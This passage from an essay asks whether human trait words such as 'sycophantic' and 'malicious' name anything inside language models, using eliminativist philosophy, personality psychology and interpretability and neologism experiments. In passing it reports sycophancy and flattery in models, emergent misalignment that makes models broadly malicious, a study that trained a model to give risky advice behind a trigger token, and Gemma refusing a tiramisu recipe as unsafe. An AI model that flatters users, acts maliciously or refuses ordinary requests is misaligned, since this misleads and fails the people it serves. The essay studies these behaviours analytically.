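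Stephen Stich's 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* made a different argument against beliefs. Folk psychology classifies beliefs by what they are about. Stich objected that this classification is vague, ignores causally important differences between mental states, and breaks down for very young children and people with mental illness. Horgan and Woodward take him to argue that if a mature cognitive psychology has no states that match beliefs, there are no beliefs.

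That inference needs another step. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Stich himself noted that people don't doubt the existence of chairs, even though "chair" isn't a useful scientific category. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan similarly notes that quantum physics doesn't vindicate the everyday category of tables, yet nobody infers that there are no tables. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* adds the example of classical genetics, which has not reduced to molecular genetics and is no worse for it. By the same reasoning, we can't eliminate a trait word just because a dictionary has no feature for it.

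### A network with no beliefs in it

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, tried to supply the missing step by describing a system that contains nothing like a belief. They argued that if certain connectionist models of human memory are right, then there are no beliefs, but they did not argue that the models are right. Connectionist models are networks of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and today's language models descend from them.

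They said that folk psychology is committed to "propositional modularity", by which they meant that beliefs have three properties:

- Beliefs are functionally discrete, so that a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else.
- Beliefs are semantically interpretable. Each is a belief that something is the case, and people make general predictions on that basis.
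- Beliefs play a causal role, and a given belief can be at work on one occasion and idle on another.

A story about Inspector Clouseau illustrates the last property. A butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on what he knew about the hotel, the train, or both. According to folk psychology, there is a fact about which of these he relied on.

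To show how a system could lack such states, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to sort 16 sentences into true and false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". They encoded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, the first eight for the animal and the last eight for the property. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

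The trained network stores all 16 answers in 68 connection strengths and five adjustable constants. Each of these 73 numbers helps encode many different sentences. No part of the network stands for "Dogs have fur", and according to Ramsey and colleagues it makes no sense to ask whether that piece of information played a role when the network responded to some other sentence.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". If the networks stored each sentence separately, they could differ in just one place, but they differed in many. Countless other networks could store "Dogs have fur", and Ramsey and colleagues argue that these would share no projectible feature that anyone could describe in connectionist terms. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural category, but they would not form one if described by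 their connection strengths.

The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks, because networks trained from different random starting points usually end up with different connection strengths even if the training sentences are identical. Unless A and B started with the same connection strengths, most of the differences between them may be unrelated to fish eggs.

A more important objection is that the network might store sentences separately in some unnoticed way. Computers scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, but a programmer who knows the addresses can delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a code in the network would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that one was likely.

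### What features restore

Thirty years later, dictionary learning produced something like the hidden code. A language model's individual neurons look as hard to interpret as the hidden units of Network A, but a feature such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge has a recognizable meaning and affects what the model writes.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) uses a different example to argue that language models represent the world. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers also edited the activations to change the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

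"This square is black" is close to a belief because it can be true or false. Most features that researchers have named don't represent claims like this. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is more like a topic than a belief, since it is active whenever the bridge comes up, whether the text praises it, denies that it is red or asks where it is.

Features are also active only while the model is processing an input. Ramsey and colleagues rejected the idea that Network A's belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity that the sentence produces in its four hidden units, because beliefs persist when nobody is using them. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, including while asleep, whereas the activity disappears as soon as the input changes. The objection applies at least as strongly to traits. A feature that is active while a model flatters someone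 can at most be the trait in operation, because whatever makes the model a flatterer between conversations is in its connection strengths.

The lasting trait could be a disposition to produce that activity. Ramsey and colleagues also argued that no disposition in such a network is separable from the others, but this seems too strong for language models. The attention heads behind much of Llama's sycophantic agreement are permanent parts of the model, and Chen and colleagues switched them off with little loss of accuracy. These heads are therefore a lasting and fairly separable basis for one kind of sycophancy.

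It remains hard to tell which of several states caused a particular answer. The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test in which a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted that way without it. Stich replied in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991) that the test fails when another belief would have led to the same action. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have thought of the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that his belief about the train wasn't a cause. Experiments that switch off a feature have the same weakness. If the answer stays the same, the feature may have had no effect on it, or another feature may have produced it instead.

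On balance, features are a good reply to the claim that trained networks have no discrete, meaningful parts. But Churchland's worry remains, because these parts may match everyday words as badly as the chemical elements matched the alchemists' spirits.

### The dispute over human character

Churchland, Stich and Ramsey wrote mainly about beliefs. Psychology offers a closer precedent for traits, where the argument was about behaviour and didn't require evidence of what happens inside people's heads.

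In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave more than 8,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. The average correlation between children's honesty in one setting and in another was only about 0.23. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed decades of such work and found that correlations between a person's behaviour in different situations, or between questionnaire scores and behaviour, seldom exceeded about 0.3, which accounts for 9% of the variance.

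Small features of a situation, meanwhile, seemed to matter a great deal:

| Experiment | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isen and Levin (1972) | Whether people found a coin in a phone booth | 14 of 16 who found one helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, against 1 of 25 who didn't |
| Darley and Batson (1973) | How much of a hurry theology students were in | 63% of the unhurried stopped for a man slumped in a doorway, against 10% of the most hurried |
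| Milgram (1963) | Nothing: an experimenter told everyone to continue | 26 of 40 men went on to what they thought were 450-volt shocks |

In 1999 the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued from results like these that there may be no character traits of the kind people ordinarily believe in. In his view, people see someone behave badly, overlook the situation and invent a trait to explain it. John Doris's *Lack of Character* (2002) is more careful. It rejects broad traits, such as honesty across all sorts of situations, but accepts narrow ones, such as being reliably honest in exams but not at cards.

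The experiments in the table only weakly support Harman's conclusion. Each person took part once, so we can't tell whether the students who stopped would have stopped again the following week. Situations can have large effects on everyone while some people remain consistently more helpful than others. The coin experiment was also small, and attempts to repeat it had mixed results.

The low correlations are better evidence, but they concern single occasions. If the average correlation between two tests is r, the standard formula for the correlation between the total of k tests and the total of another k is

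R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If single tests correlate at r = 0.23, two totals of nine tests each correlate at about R = 0.73. Researchers can therefore learn quite a lot about a child's honesty from nine chances to cheat, but little from one. William Fleeson found a similar pattern for extraversion in a 2001 study, in which people reported how they were behaving several times a day for about two weeks. Each person varied widely from hour to hour, but their average in one week closely predicted their average in the next. Fleeson proposed that a trait is a whole distribution of behaviour, with some people spending more time at the outgoing end.

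Mischel didn't eliminate traits. In 1995, he and Yuichi Shoda suggested that a personality consists of stable "if-then" profiles. At a summer camp, one child was aggressive when warned by adults but not when teased by other children, while another showed the opposite pattern. The two children might have the same average level of aggression. Their profiles were fairly stable over the summer, so a score for "aggressive" left out something real about each child.

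Gemini's opposite rankings for factual rebuttals and personal advice suggest that language models have such profiles too. That alone is a reason to specify when a trait word applies, as Mischel and Shoda did. Eliminating the word would require the stronger finding that the behaviours barely correlate even when researchers combine results from many tests.

### The argument applied to language models

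With these materials, the argument for eliminating a trait word looks like this:

1. A trait word posits one inner state that produces a whole family of behaviours.
2. No feature of the model plays that part.
3. When a theory is badly false, its terms name nothing.
4. Therefore the trait word names nothing in the model.

### Dispositions or inner causes

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) gives a reason to reject the opening premise. Ryle argued that calling a glass brittle means saying that it would shatter if struck, not reporting an event inside it. Similarly, calling a man vain means saying that he tends to talk about himself, seek praise and avoid criticism. On this view, "sycophantic" describes how a model would respond to certain users, and no discovery about features could show that the word names nothing. It could apply to models with different features, just as a windowpane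 and a biscuit are both brittle even though they break for different reasons.

Gordon Allport, one of the founders of personality psychology, held the opposite view. In *Personality* (1937) he described a trait as a real system in a person's nervous system that makes many different stimuli equivalent and guides consistent behaviour. If "sycophantic" means something like this, a user's boast, a false claim and a request for feedback should all put the model into a common internal state that shapes its answer. Experiments with features can show that these inputs don't produce such a state.

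Everyday speech supports both. "She praised the speech because she's a sycophant, not because she liked it" sounds like a causal claim, and it assumes there is a fact about which cause produced the praise, much as Clouseau's case does. The dictionary definition also lends support because it includes a self-seeking motive, but researchers who study language models mostly leave motive out. So the premise is more plausible for the ordinary word than for the technical term.

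Some philosophers deny that everyday psychology makes any commitments about inner workings. Radu Bogdan describes it as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, and rejects the idea that it presupposes a definite architecture of the mind. Eliminativists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that a word can refer to nothing even if it isn't part of a theory, as long as the concept sets requirements that nothing in the world comes close to meeting. Cherubs, for example, don't exist, even though the concept doesn't belong to any scientific theory.

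That answer is fair, but it doesn't show that being sycophantic requires a single inner cause. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, warn that "folk psychology" is ambiguous in a way that matters for eliminativism. Trait words have a similar ambiguity. The everyday theory of sycophancy could be what people would say about sycophants if asked, or whatever knowledge guides their use of the word. Many of the users who called GPT-4o sycophantic had probably never considered how many inner causes sycophancy would require.

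Ryle's reading therefore protects trait words from the discovery that a model has two features where people expected one, but not from results like Mischel's. If the behaviours covered by a word don't correlate, the supposed disposition is only a list, like the alchemist's redefinition of mercury.

### No feature, or no inner state

If we accept Allport's view, the argument depends on the claim that no feature does what the trait is supposed to do. This is often true of single features. Even the toxic persona feature, the closest match for "malicious", acts together with features for sarcasm and satire.

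But a trait's inner cause doesn't have to be a single dictionary feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, eliminative materialists hold that mental states will not be found at any level of analysis. To support that conclusion, the premise would have to rule out combinations of features, directions found from labelled examples, attention heads and anything else that could produce the behaviours together. The evidence so far doesn't rule these out. Refusal, for instance, has a small core of recurring features.

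The result may also vary between models. Factual and opinion sycophancy share a direction in Gemma, but mostly not in Llama. An eliminativist who relied on this premise would have to say that the same word, used in the same sense, names something in one chatbot and nothing in another. That could be true, since a word for a disease can apply to one patient and not to the next. But nobody can eliminate a trait word for language models in general by studying only one of them.

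The word "one" is also a problem, because whether sycophancy has one cause or two depends on how far back the causes are traced. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for praise and agreement in the models they studied, but Sun and colleagues increased several kinds of sycophancy at once with a feature for addressing someone. Allport could accept a shared early cause with separate effects, but the feature for addressing someone is too general to be sycophancy itself, because polite disagreement also requires it.

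### Whether a false theory names nothing

The remaining premise is that if a theory is false, its terms refer to nothing. Stich's 1983 argument relied on this premise tacitly, and Stich later became its best-known critic. In *Do True Believers Exist?* he points out that it is easy to confuse the claim that folk psychology says many false things about beliefs with the claim that there are no beliefs. To get from the first claim to the second, an eliminativist needs a theory of reference, an account of what makes a word refer to a thing.

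Eliminativists usually assumed a description theory, in which a theoretical term refers to whatever fits all or nearly all of the theory's claims. If nothing fits, the term refers to nothing. Stich objects that a strict description theory makes elimination far too easy. Every current theory probably contains some false claims, so hardly anything scientists now believe in would exist.

A strict description theory would quickly eliminate the word "sycophantic". Suppose that, in the everyday conception, a sycophant flatters people, agrees with them against better judgement, does so for personal advantage, and does all this out of a single tendency. A chatbot may well fit the first two parts. But there is no good evidence that it seeks personal advantage, and in some models the behaviour seems to come from at least two tendencies. Half the description fits, and nobody has given a principled reason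 why half should be enough or too little.

Lycan preferred a causal-historical theory of reference, which Hilary Putnam had developed for words such as "water" and "tiger". On this theory, a word refers to whatever people were in contact with when they began to use it, even if they were wrong about its nature. Lycan expected "belief" to refer to a real inner state that has only a few of the properties people ascribe to it. In the same way, "sycophancy" in a model would refer to something real, namely whatever was producing the answers that people complained about, even if the everyday conception of it was mistaken in some ways.

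In 1990 Stich and his co-authors thought Lycan's view made elimination too hard. Chemists were in contact with something when they spoke of phlogiston, so on Lycan's view it is unclear why we shouldn't say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. Stich and his co-authors wanted a theory that allowed Copernicus to be talking about the same planets as Ptolemy without implying that phlogiston exists, but they had none to offer. They said it was a judgement call whether the new entities are different enough from the old to count as a replacement.

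By 1991 Stich had given up on finding a correct theory of reference. He argued that no such theory is correct in cases like these, so eliminativism is probably neither true nor false. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Stich and His Critics*, Stich argued in his 1996 book *Deconstructing the Mind* that many different relations hold between words and the world, each useful for different purposes. If so, there is no single right answer to whether "belief" refers or whether beliefs exist. This undermines confident defenders of beliefs as much as eliminativists.

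Frank Jackson replied that only some of these relations matter for deciding what exists, namely those that capture what people assert when they use a sentence. Michael Devitt thought that philosophers should ask directly what exists instead of approaching the question through language. His advice seems sensible for trait words. We can ask whether praise and agreement go together in a model, and what produces them, without first settling what "sycophancy" refers to. Once we know the answers, there may be little left to dispute about whether the word is empty.

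Dropping a word, the practical half of elimination, doesn't depend on whether the word refers to anything. Early eliminative materialists often confused dropping a word with denying that it refers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains. People stopped explaining illness by demons because there weren't any. Medical writers may prefer "infectious agents" to "germs" because it is more exact, although germs are real. A company could likewise replace "sycophancy" with separate scores for praise and agreement because they are more exact, without implying that sycophancy doesn't exist.

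### Findings that would eliminate a word

The argument could still succeed for a particular trait word. An eliminativist would need evidence about behaviour as well as features, because without the behavioural evidence the word can be kept as the name of a disposition.

The case for eliminating a trait word would be supported if the behaviours it covers hardly correlated. Suppose researchers gave a large number of models 18 tests of sycophancy, and the average correlation between two tests was 0.02. By the formula above, a total over nine of the tests would correlate at only about 0.16 with a total over the other nine, so a model's results on one half would barely help predict its results on the other. With the average correlation that Hartshorne and May found in schoolchildren, the figure would be 0.73, and the word would be worth keeping for rough predictions. Researchers would also have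 to check for correlations within single models, since a word might be useless for comparing models and still describe how each behaves over time.

To justify eliminating a trait word, the mismatch between the word and the model's features would have to appear with more than one dictionary of features, and with methods that use no dictionary. Steering any one of the behaviours grouped under the word should leave the others unchanged, even when they have room to change. No group of features or attention heads should produce the behaviours together, and no combination of features should identify the cases the word covers. Researchers would also need a better set of categories, as chemists had when they gave up phlogiston. Those categories should predict how a model will act in new situations, and adding the old word should not improve the predictions.

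"Malicious" is a poor candidate for elimination by this standard. Emergent misalignment shows that the behaviours the word covers go together more closely than expected. "Sycophantic" is a stronger candidate, but different kinds of sycophancy increased together in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, so they probably have something in common.

"Narcissistic" may be the nearest candidate for elimination, since the features that changed the model's choices in Berg and Lulla's experiment did not match the trait words. Eliminating the word would also require showing that narcissistic behaviours don't occur together in that model. The experiment's 12 situations can't show this, because Berg and Lulla scored them for antisocial behaviour in general.

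## Revising trait words and coining new ones

Researchers can sometimes revise a trait word that fits a model badly. Berg and Lulla's results might justify narrowing the meaning of "narcissistic" or replacing it with two words, as scientists have done with many of their own terms.

### Between keeping a term and dropping it

In 1974 the philosopher Steven Savitt distinguished theory changes that keep the old theory's entities from those that discard them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this distinction to explain eliminativism. Clifford Hooker, Paul and Patricia Churchland and John Bickle treated the two kinds of change as ends of a range. On Hooker's account, scientists try to rebuild the old theory inside the new one, usually with some simplifying assumptions. They keep the old terms if the rebuilt version closely resembles the original and drop them if it hardly resembles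 it.

Light is close to a clear case of keeping a term. Physicists identified it with electromagnetic radiation and corrected many earlier ideas about it, but they never concluded that light didn't exist. Phlogiston is a clear case of eliminating a term, because nothing in the chemistry of oxygen does what phlogiston was supposed to do.

Newton's "mass" falls somewhere in the middle. In Newton's theory, an object's mass is the same for every observer, and mass times velocity gives momentum. In special relativity no single quantity does both. Rest mass, m₀, is the same for every observer, while the quantity that gives momentum when multiplied by velocity is relativistic mass:

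m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At 10% of the speed of light the two masses differ by only 0.5%, but at 87% of it one is about twice the other. Physicists kept the word "mass" and now mostly use it for rest mass. Newton's single concept of mass still works well at everyday speeds.

"Sycophantic" could be a similar case. If praise and agreement usually rise and fall together in ordinary conversations, using one word for both does little harm there. The difference would start to matter when a company trains a model to do less of one of them, much as the two masses differ noticeably only at high speed.

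The range has no clear point at which revision becomes elimination, though. It is also hard to apply to language models, because Hooker had in mind one theory replacing another. A feature dictionary is mostly a list of parts, with few general laws about how they produce behaviour, so there is not yet much of a theory in which to rebuild folk psychology.

### Emotion, concepts and memory

Philosophers have argued over whether to break up several mental categories. In *What Emotions Really Are* (1997), Paul Griffiths argued that "emotion" covers at least two very different things. Sudden fear, anger and disgust are quick, automatic responses that can occur against a person's better judgement, as when someone recoils from a snake behind glass. They have typical facial expressions, and the psychologist Paul Ekman found that people in very different cultures could recognize them. Guilt and envy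 can last for months, have no typical expression, and depend much more on what the person thinks.

Griffiths concluded that findings about one group would not carry over to the other. He wanted the general term "eliminated from our psychological vocabulary" but was willing to keep narrower categories. Elimination and revision are therefore compatible, since his proposal eliminates one word and revises the more specific vocabulary.

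Jesse Prinz replied that the slower emotions may be built from the quick ones. Guilt, for example, could be sadness that a person has learned to feel about their own wrongdoing. If so, the two groups have more in common than Griffiths thought, and the general word "emotion" has a basis.

Edouard Machery made a similar argument about concepts in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). Psychologists had three rival accounts of what a concept is, and Machery thought that each was right about some mental representations:

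- A prototype stores what is typical of a category. People classify a robin as a bird faster than they classify a penguin.
- An exemplar is a memory of one particular member, and people sometimes classify a new object by its similarity to one they remember.
- A theory stores causal knowledge. Older children say that a raccoon altered to look like a skunk is still a raccoon.

According to Machery, these have so little in common that psychologists should drop the term "concept" and study each separately. Daniel Weiskopf replied that they can still belong to one functional category, because people use all of them to classify things, draw inferences and form more complex thoughts.

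Gualtiero Piccinini and Sam Scott also argued that concepts might split, but they rejected Machery's route to that conclusion. In a comment on *Splitting Concepts*, Machery's post about that exchange, a reader distinguished the question of whether different tasks require independent processes in the brain from the question of whether the various kinds of concepts share any nontrivial properties. The same distinction applies to trait words. Showing that a model produces praise and agreement by separate processes doesn't settle whether the two behaviors have important properties in common.

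Episodic memory, a person's memory of particular events in their own life, raises a different problem. Khalidi (2017), in *Crosscutting psycho-neural taxonomies*, reviews evidence that recalling an event often changes the memory of it. In one well-known experiment, people read a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", and many later said that "sleep" had been on it. Some philosophers conclude that remembering is a way of imagining the past. On that view, remembering your own tenth birthday party does not differ in principle from imagining your mother's tenth birthday party.

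Khalidi wants to keep the distinction and base it on causal history. Remembering and misremembering both start from an earlier representation of the event, although misremembering distorts it more. Confabulation has no such origin, even if the story happens to be true. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome often confabulate, and Khalidi's account fits one explanation of the syndrome, which is that it cuts episodic memory off from the systems that produce speech.

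Neuroscientists mostly classify brain states by their present structure and activity, which may be the same whether a person is remembering or misremembering. Khalidi therefore expects psychological and neural categories to cross-cut. He compares them to "forelimb" and "flying", categories that biologists need even though they cross-cut. The forelimbs of bats, cats and dolphins share a structure but are used for flying, walking and swimming, while insects fly with a quite different structure.

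The same could be true of sycophancy. Suppose a model tells two users that their business plans should work. It tells the first user this because the plan is good, but it would have criticized the second user's plan if the user hadn't sounded so proud of it. A feature for approval might be equally active in both answers. The feature would then cross-cut "sycophantic", but the word would still be sound because it classifies answers partly by what led to them. To find the difference, researchers would have to examine how the model processed the user's message as well as the answer itself.

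This defence could protect a bad category as easily as a good one. Some neuroimaging results seem to merge episodic memory with imagination. *What's (episodic) memory good for anyway?*, a reply to Khalidi, asks what would count as decisive evidence against episodic memory if these results do not. Anyone who defends a trait word by appealing to causal history faces the same question. They should say in advance how the histories differ and what they would expect to observe if there were no difference.

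Khalidi's own criterion is also hard to apply, because psychologists usually can't observe where a memory came from and use accuracy as a substitute. Khalidi (2023), in *Episodic Memory*, adds that each such memory is unlikely to have its own stored trace in the brain. By contrast, Andonovski et al. (2024), in *Eliminating episodic memory*, find grounds for optimism that specialized episodic processes exist, and sketch revised versions of the view that episodic memory is real.

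Unlike a person's tenth birthday, a conversation with a language model can be rerun, so a researcher can remove the user's proud remark and see whether the answer changes.

### Revising the categories to fit the brain

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about cognitive ontology, the list of mental processes that a science of the mind should recognize. It arose because brain regions rarely match the items on the existing list. Michael Anderson collected evidence that a single region typically takes part in many kinds of task, a phenomenon he calls neural reuse.

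One response is to revise the list. Khalidi counts Anderson and Russell Poldrack among the revisionists. In a 2009 study, Poldrack, Yaroslav Halchenko and Stephen Hanson trained classifiers on brain scans of people doing eight different tasks. The classifiers identified the task from a new person's scan 80% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. The researchers then looked for a few dimensions of brain activity common to all the tasks and asked which mental processes each dimension best matched. Anderson has similarly proposed deriving new mental categories from large collections of brain data.

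The revisions can be modest. Neuroscientists long associated the amygdala with fear, but Khalidi reports that Kristen Lindquist and colleagues suggest it responds to anything new or important to the person. That is still a psychological category, so this revision doesn't replace psychology with biology.

Khalidi contrasts revisionism with contextualism, on which a brain region's function depends on the other regions active with it. Sodium contributes differently to table salt than to lye, and a region might likewise do different things with different partners. If features work like this, renaming them will not be enough, and researchers will need words for combinations of features. For example, a sarcasm feature might help a model write a funny film review in one context and harmful advice in another, and no revised trait word would fit it in both.

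*Neuroscientific kinds through the lens of scientific practice* is more pessimistic, arguing that the way neuroscientists work is poorly suited to discovering natural kinds of cognitive capacities. Research on language models may have a similar weakness. The classifiers in the 2009 study learned from tasks that people had already labelled, and most probes for sycophancy are trained the same way. Predicting those labels accurately does not show that they are the best ones.

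### Why mechanisms don't settle where to divide

Revisionists often assume that researchers will know how to divide a category once they understand its mechanisms. Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds gives this assumption some support. For Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. That mechanism also makes the category projectible, meaning that finding a few of the properties is a reason to expect the rest.

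Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, explain the rule that seems to follow. Psychiatrists should split schizophrenia into two disorders if it turned out to have two mechanisms, and lump major and minor depression together if they turned out to have the same one.

But Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that deciding where a mechanism begins and ends, and whether two mechanisms are of the same type, depends partly on convention. Onishi and Serpico divide his argument into three problems, all of which arise for language models.

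What counts as part of a mechanism depends on what someone wants to explain. The feature for addressing someone, for example, could be part of the mechanism of sycophancy or only a background condition, like electricity in an account of how a word processor checks spelling. Praise and agreement share part of their mechanism on the first view but perhaps not on the second, and the experimental results would be the same either way.

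The number of categories a description favours also depends on its level of detail. Llama can be accurately described as having a single mechanism through which pressure from the user makes a wrong answer more likely or, in more detail, as having separate attention heads for different kinds of pressure.

Causes and results also don't always match one to one. Onishi and Serpico note that several causes can lead to HIV infection and the same cluster of symptoms, while late-stage syphilis can produce different conditions from the same original cause. Emergent misalignment resembles the HIV case, since training on either insecure code or bad car advice can make a model broadly malicious. Someone who wants to prevent the problem may classify models by their training data, while someone trying to repair a model may care more about which features are active.

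Philosophers have tried to avoid these problems by dropping the requirement of a mechanism. Khalidi proposes that natural kinds are highly connected points in a network of causes. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, prefers to judge a category by how stable its cluster of properties is, whatever maintains it. Onishi and Serpico reply that Khalidi's version still depends on people's interests, and that Slater's cannot explain some inferences scientists make, because these rely on knowledge of underlying processes.

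Craver's argument doesn't make the choice arbitrary, because whether one steering vector will reduce both factual and opinion sycophancy is a fact about the model. The answer is close to yes for Gemma but mostly no for Llama. But the features don't determine which question to ask. Before dividing a trait word, a company has to decide whether it wants to predict the model's behaviour, repair it or explain it to users, because these purposes could lead to different divisions.

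### New words for machine concepts

All these remedies start from words people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that these words are not enough, because people and machines form different concepts. They propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

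Some of their examples come from games. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that surprised expert players, and it may have been following a pattern that people had no concept for. Other researchers later extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. People can therefore learn at least some machine concepts that are unfamiliar to them.

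A familiar word can also hide differences between a human concept and a model's. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. A label such as "sycophancy_M" would be an easy precaution of the same kind, but it wouldn't describe the differences.

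They propose that a good new word should have a useful level of abstraction, meaning that it is general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one person's table would hardly ever be needed again. "Thing" is too general to be informative. "Doomscroll" is precise, but it describes something common enough for the word to have caught on. This standard rules out naming each of the millions of features in a large dictionary, most of which would be too specific. It is less helpful for choosing between one word for sycophancy and three, since all four might be useful.

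One objection to coining new words is that people can already describe any machine concept in ordinary language, even if the description is long. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this but reply that long descriptions are clumsy, and ask readers to imagine doing without the word "house". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish their title's claim about understanding, since a person with a long description of a concept may understand it perfectly well.

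#### How a new word is trained

They also offer a method for adding a single new token to a model's vocabulary. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The researchers start the new token with a copy of an existing word's embedding and put the token into ordinary sentences in prompts. They then adjust only the new token's embedding, so a prompt without the new word works exactly as before.

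Each training example has a chosen answer, which shows the intended meaning, and a rejected answer, which doesn't. Let c be the change since the start of training in the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability, and r the same change for the rejected answer. The loss, in the form given by Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, is

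L = −log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β is 0.2. The first term falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one, and the second falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely. Without the second term, training can make both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. This happened in early experiments, and the model's text deteriorated. With c = −5 and r = −10, for instance, the first term drops from 0.69 to 0.31, but the second rises from 0.69 to 1.31, so the total loss goes up.

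#### Length, diversity and "good"

Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on Gemma 2B, a small model. For response length, they used 700 instructions with a request such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words", and replaced "ensure" with the new word. On the test instructions, the original model never met the length requirement, and one of its tiramisu recipes was 344 words too short. With the new word, many more answers met it.

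For diversity, they trained a word on requests for an answer different from the previous ones, then asked the model to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within 10 guesses 69% of the time, and within 40 guesses over 99% of the time. Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance. The new word greatly increased that chance.

Both experiments teach the model a human concept. A third instead trains a new word for answers the model itself rates highly. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-rated answers. When they later used the new word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. For example, when given the negative request, Gemma refused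 to provide a tiramisu recipe on the grounds that it might be unsafe.

That is a small difference, and the model gave most answers a 4 anyway. It is also hard to tell how far Gemma's concept differs from the human one without the same test for the ordinary word "good", since people can also have a low opinion of refusals.

#### What the new words do in later experiments

A follow-up, by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, includes a word for flattery. On a 10-point scale, Gemma-3-4B's ordinary answers scored 1.6 for flattery and the training examples 8.5. The researchers report how much of this gap the new word closed:

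gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

The flattery word closed 103% of the gap, so its answers were slightly more flattering than the examples. But another model had written those examples after being told to flatter the user. The result shows that Gemma can learn a human category from examples, but it is little evidence of whether Gemma would have drawn the boundary in the same place. A more revealing test would be to train a word on praise alone and check whether it also increased agreement with false claims.

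The researchers also asked the model what its new words meant. For a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, one of the synonyms it gave was "lack". This makes little sense to people, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Such words, which the researchers call machine-only synonyms, are some of the best evidence that models can share a usage that people don't.

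Some of the other synonyms probably reflect the embedding that the new word started with. The model's synonyms for the flattery word included "unrivaled" and "unique", and asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the flattery gap. But the flattery word started with the embedding of "single". Another word with the same starting embedding, trained to make the model use "like" more often, got the synonyms "solitary", "lone" and "single", which had almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

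The closest thing to a new word for a machine concept is one for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People have no everyday word for such answers. When the researchers used the new word to ask for one, the model succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when they showed it five examples instead.

New words don't always combine well, however. Park and colleagues trained one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children, in Mistral 7B. Used alone, the first word closed 95.5% of its gap and the second closed 69.2%. When both were in one prompt, the figures fell to 84.5% and 23.4%. Ordinary English instructions closed 85.7% of the gap for children's answers, more than the new word did even when used alone. Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations in the follow-up, where they trained several words together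 and included combinations in the training examples.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried using a coined word as a safety measure. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing a "quarantine" context, marked by a new token, in which AI systems may behave badly. They then trained it to give risky advice with the token in its instructions, and tested it without the token. They hoped the model would behave badly only when the token was present.

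It partly did. The model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but no special documents. On tests of broader misalignment, the figures were 17% and 41%. But instructions that merely resembled the training ones brought back some of the misbehaviour even without the token, and the results did not hold reliably for smaller and larger models of the same family. Telling the model in plain English during training that it deliberately gives harmful advice reduced risky advice more, and reduced broader misalignment about as much.

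O'Brien and colleagues chose a new token because it has no existing associations to interfere with the intended meaning. Their results suggest that this lack of associations is also a weakness. The model has far less text from which to learn a coined word than an ordinary one, because only the coined word's training documents give it meaning.

### Costs of the remedies

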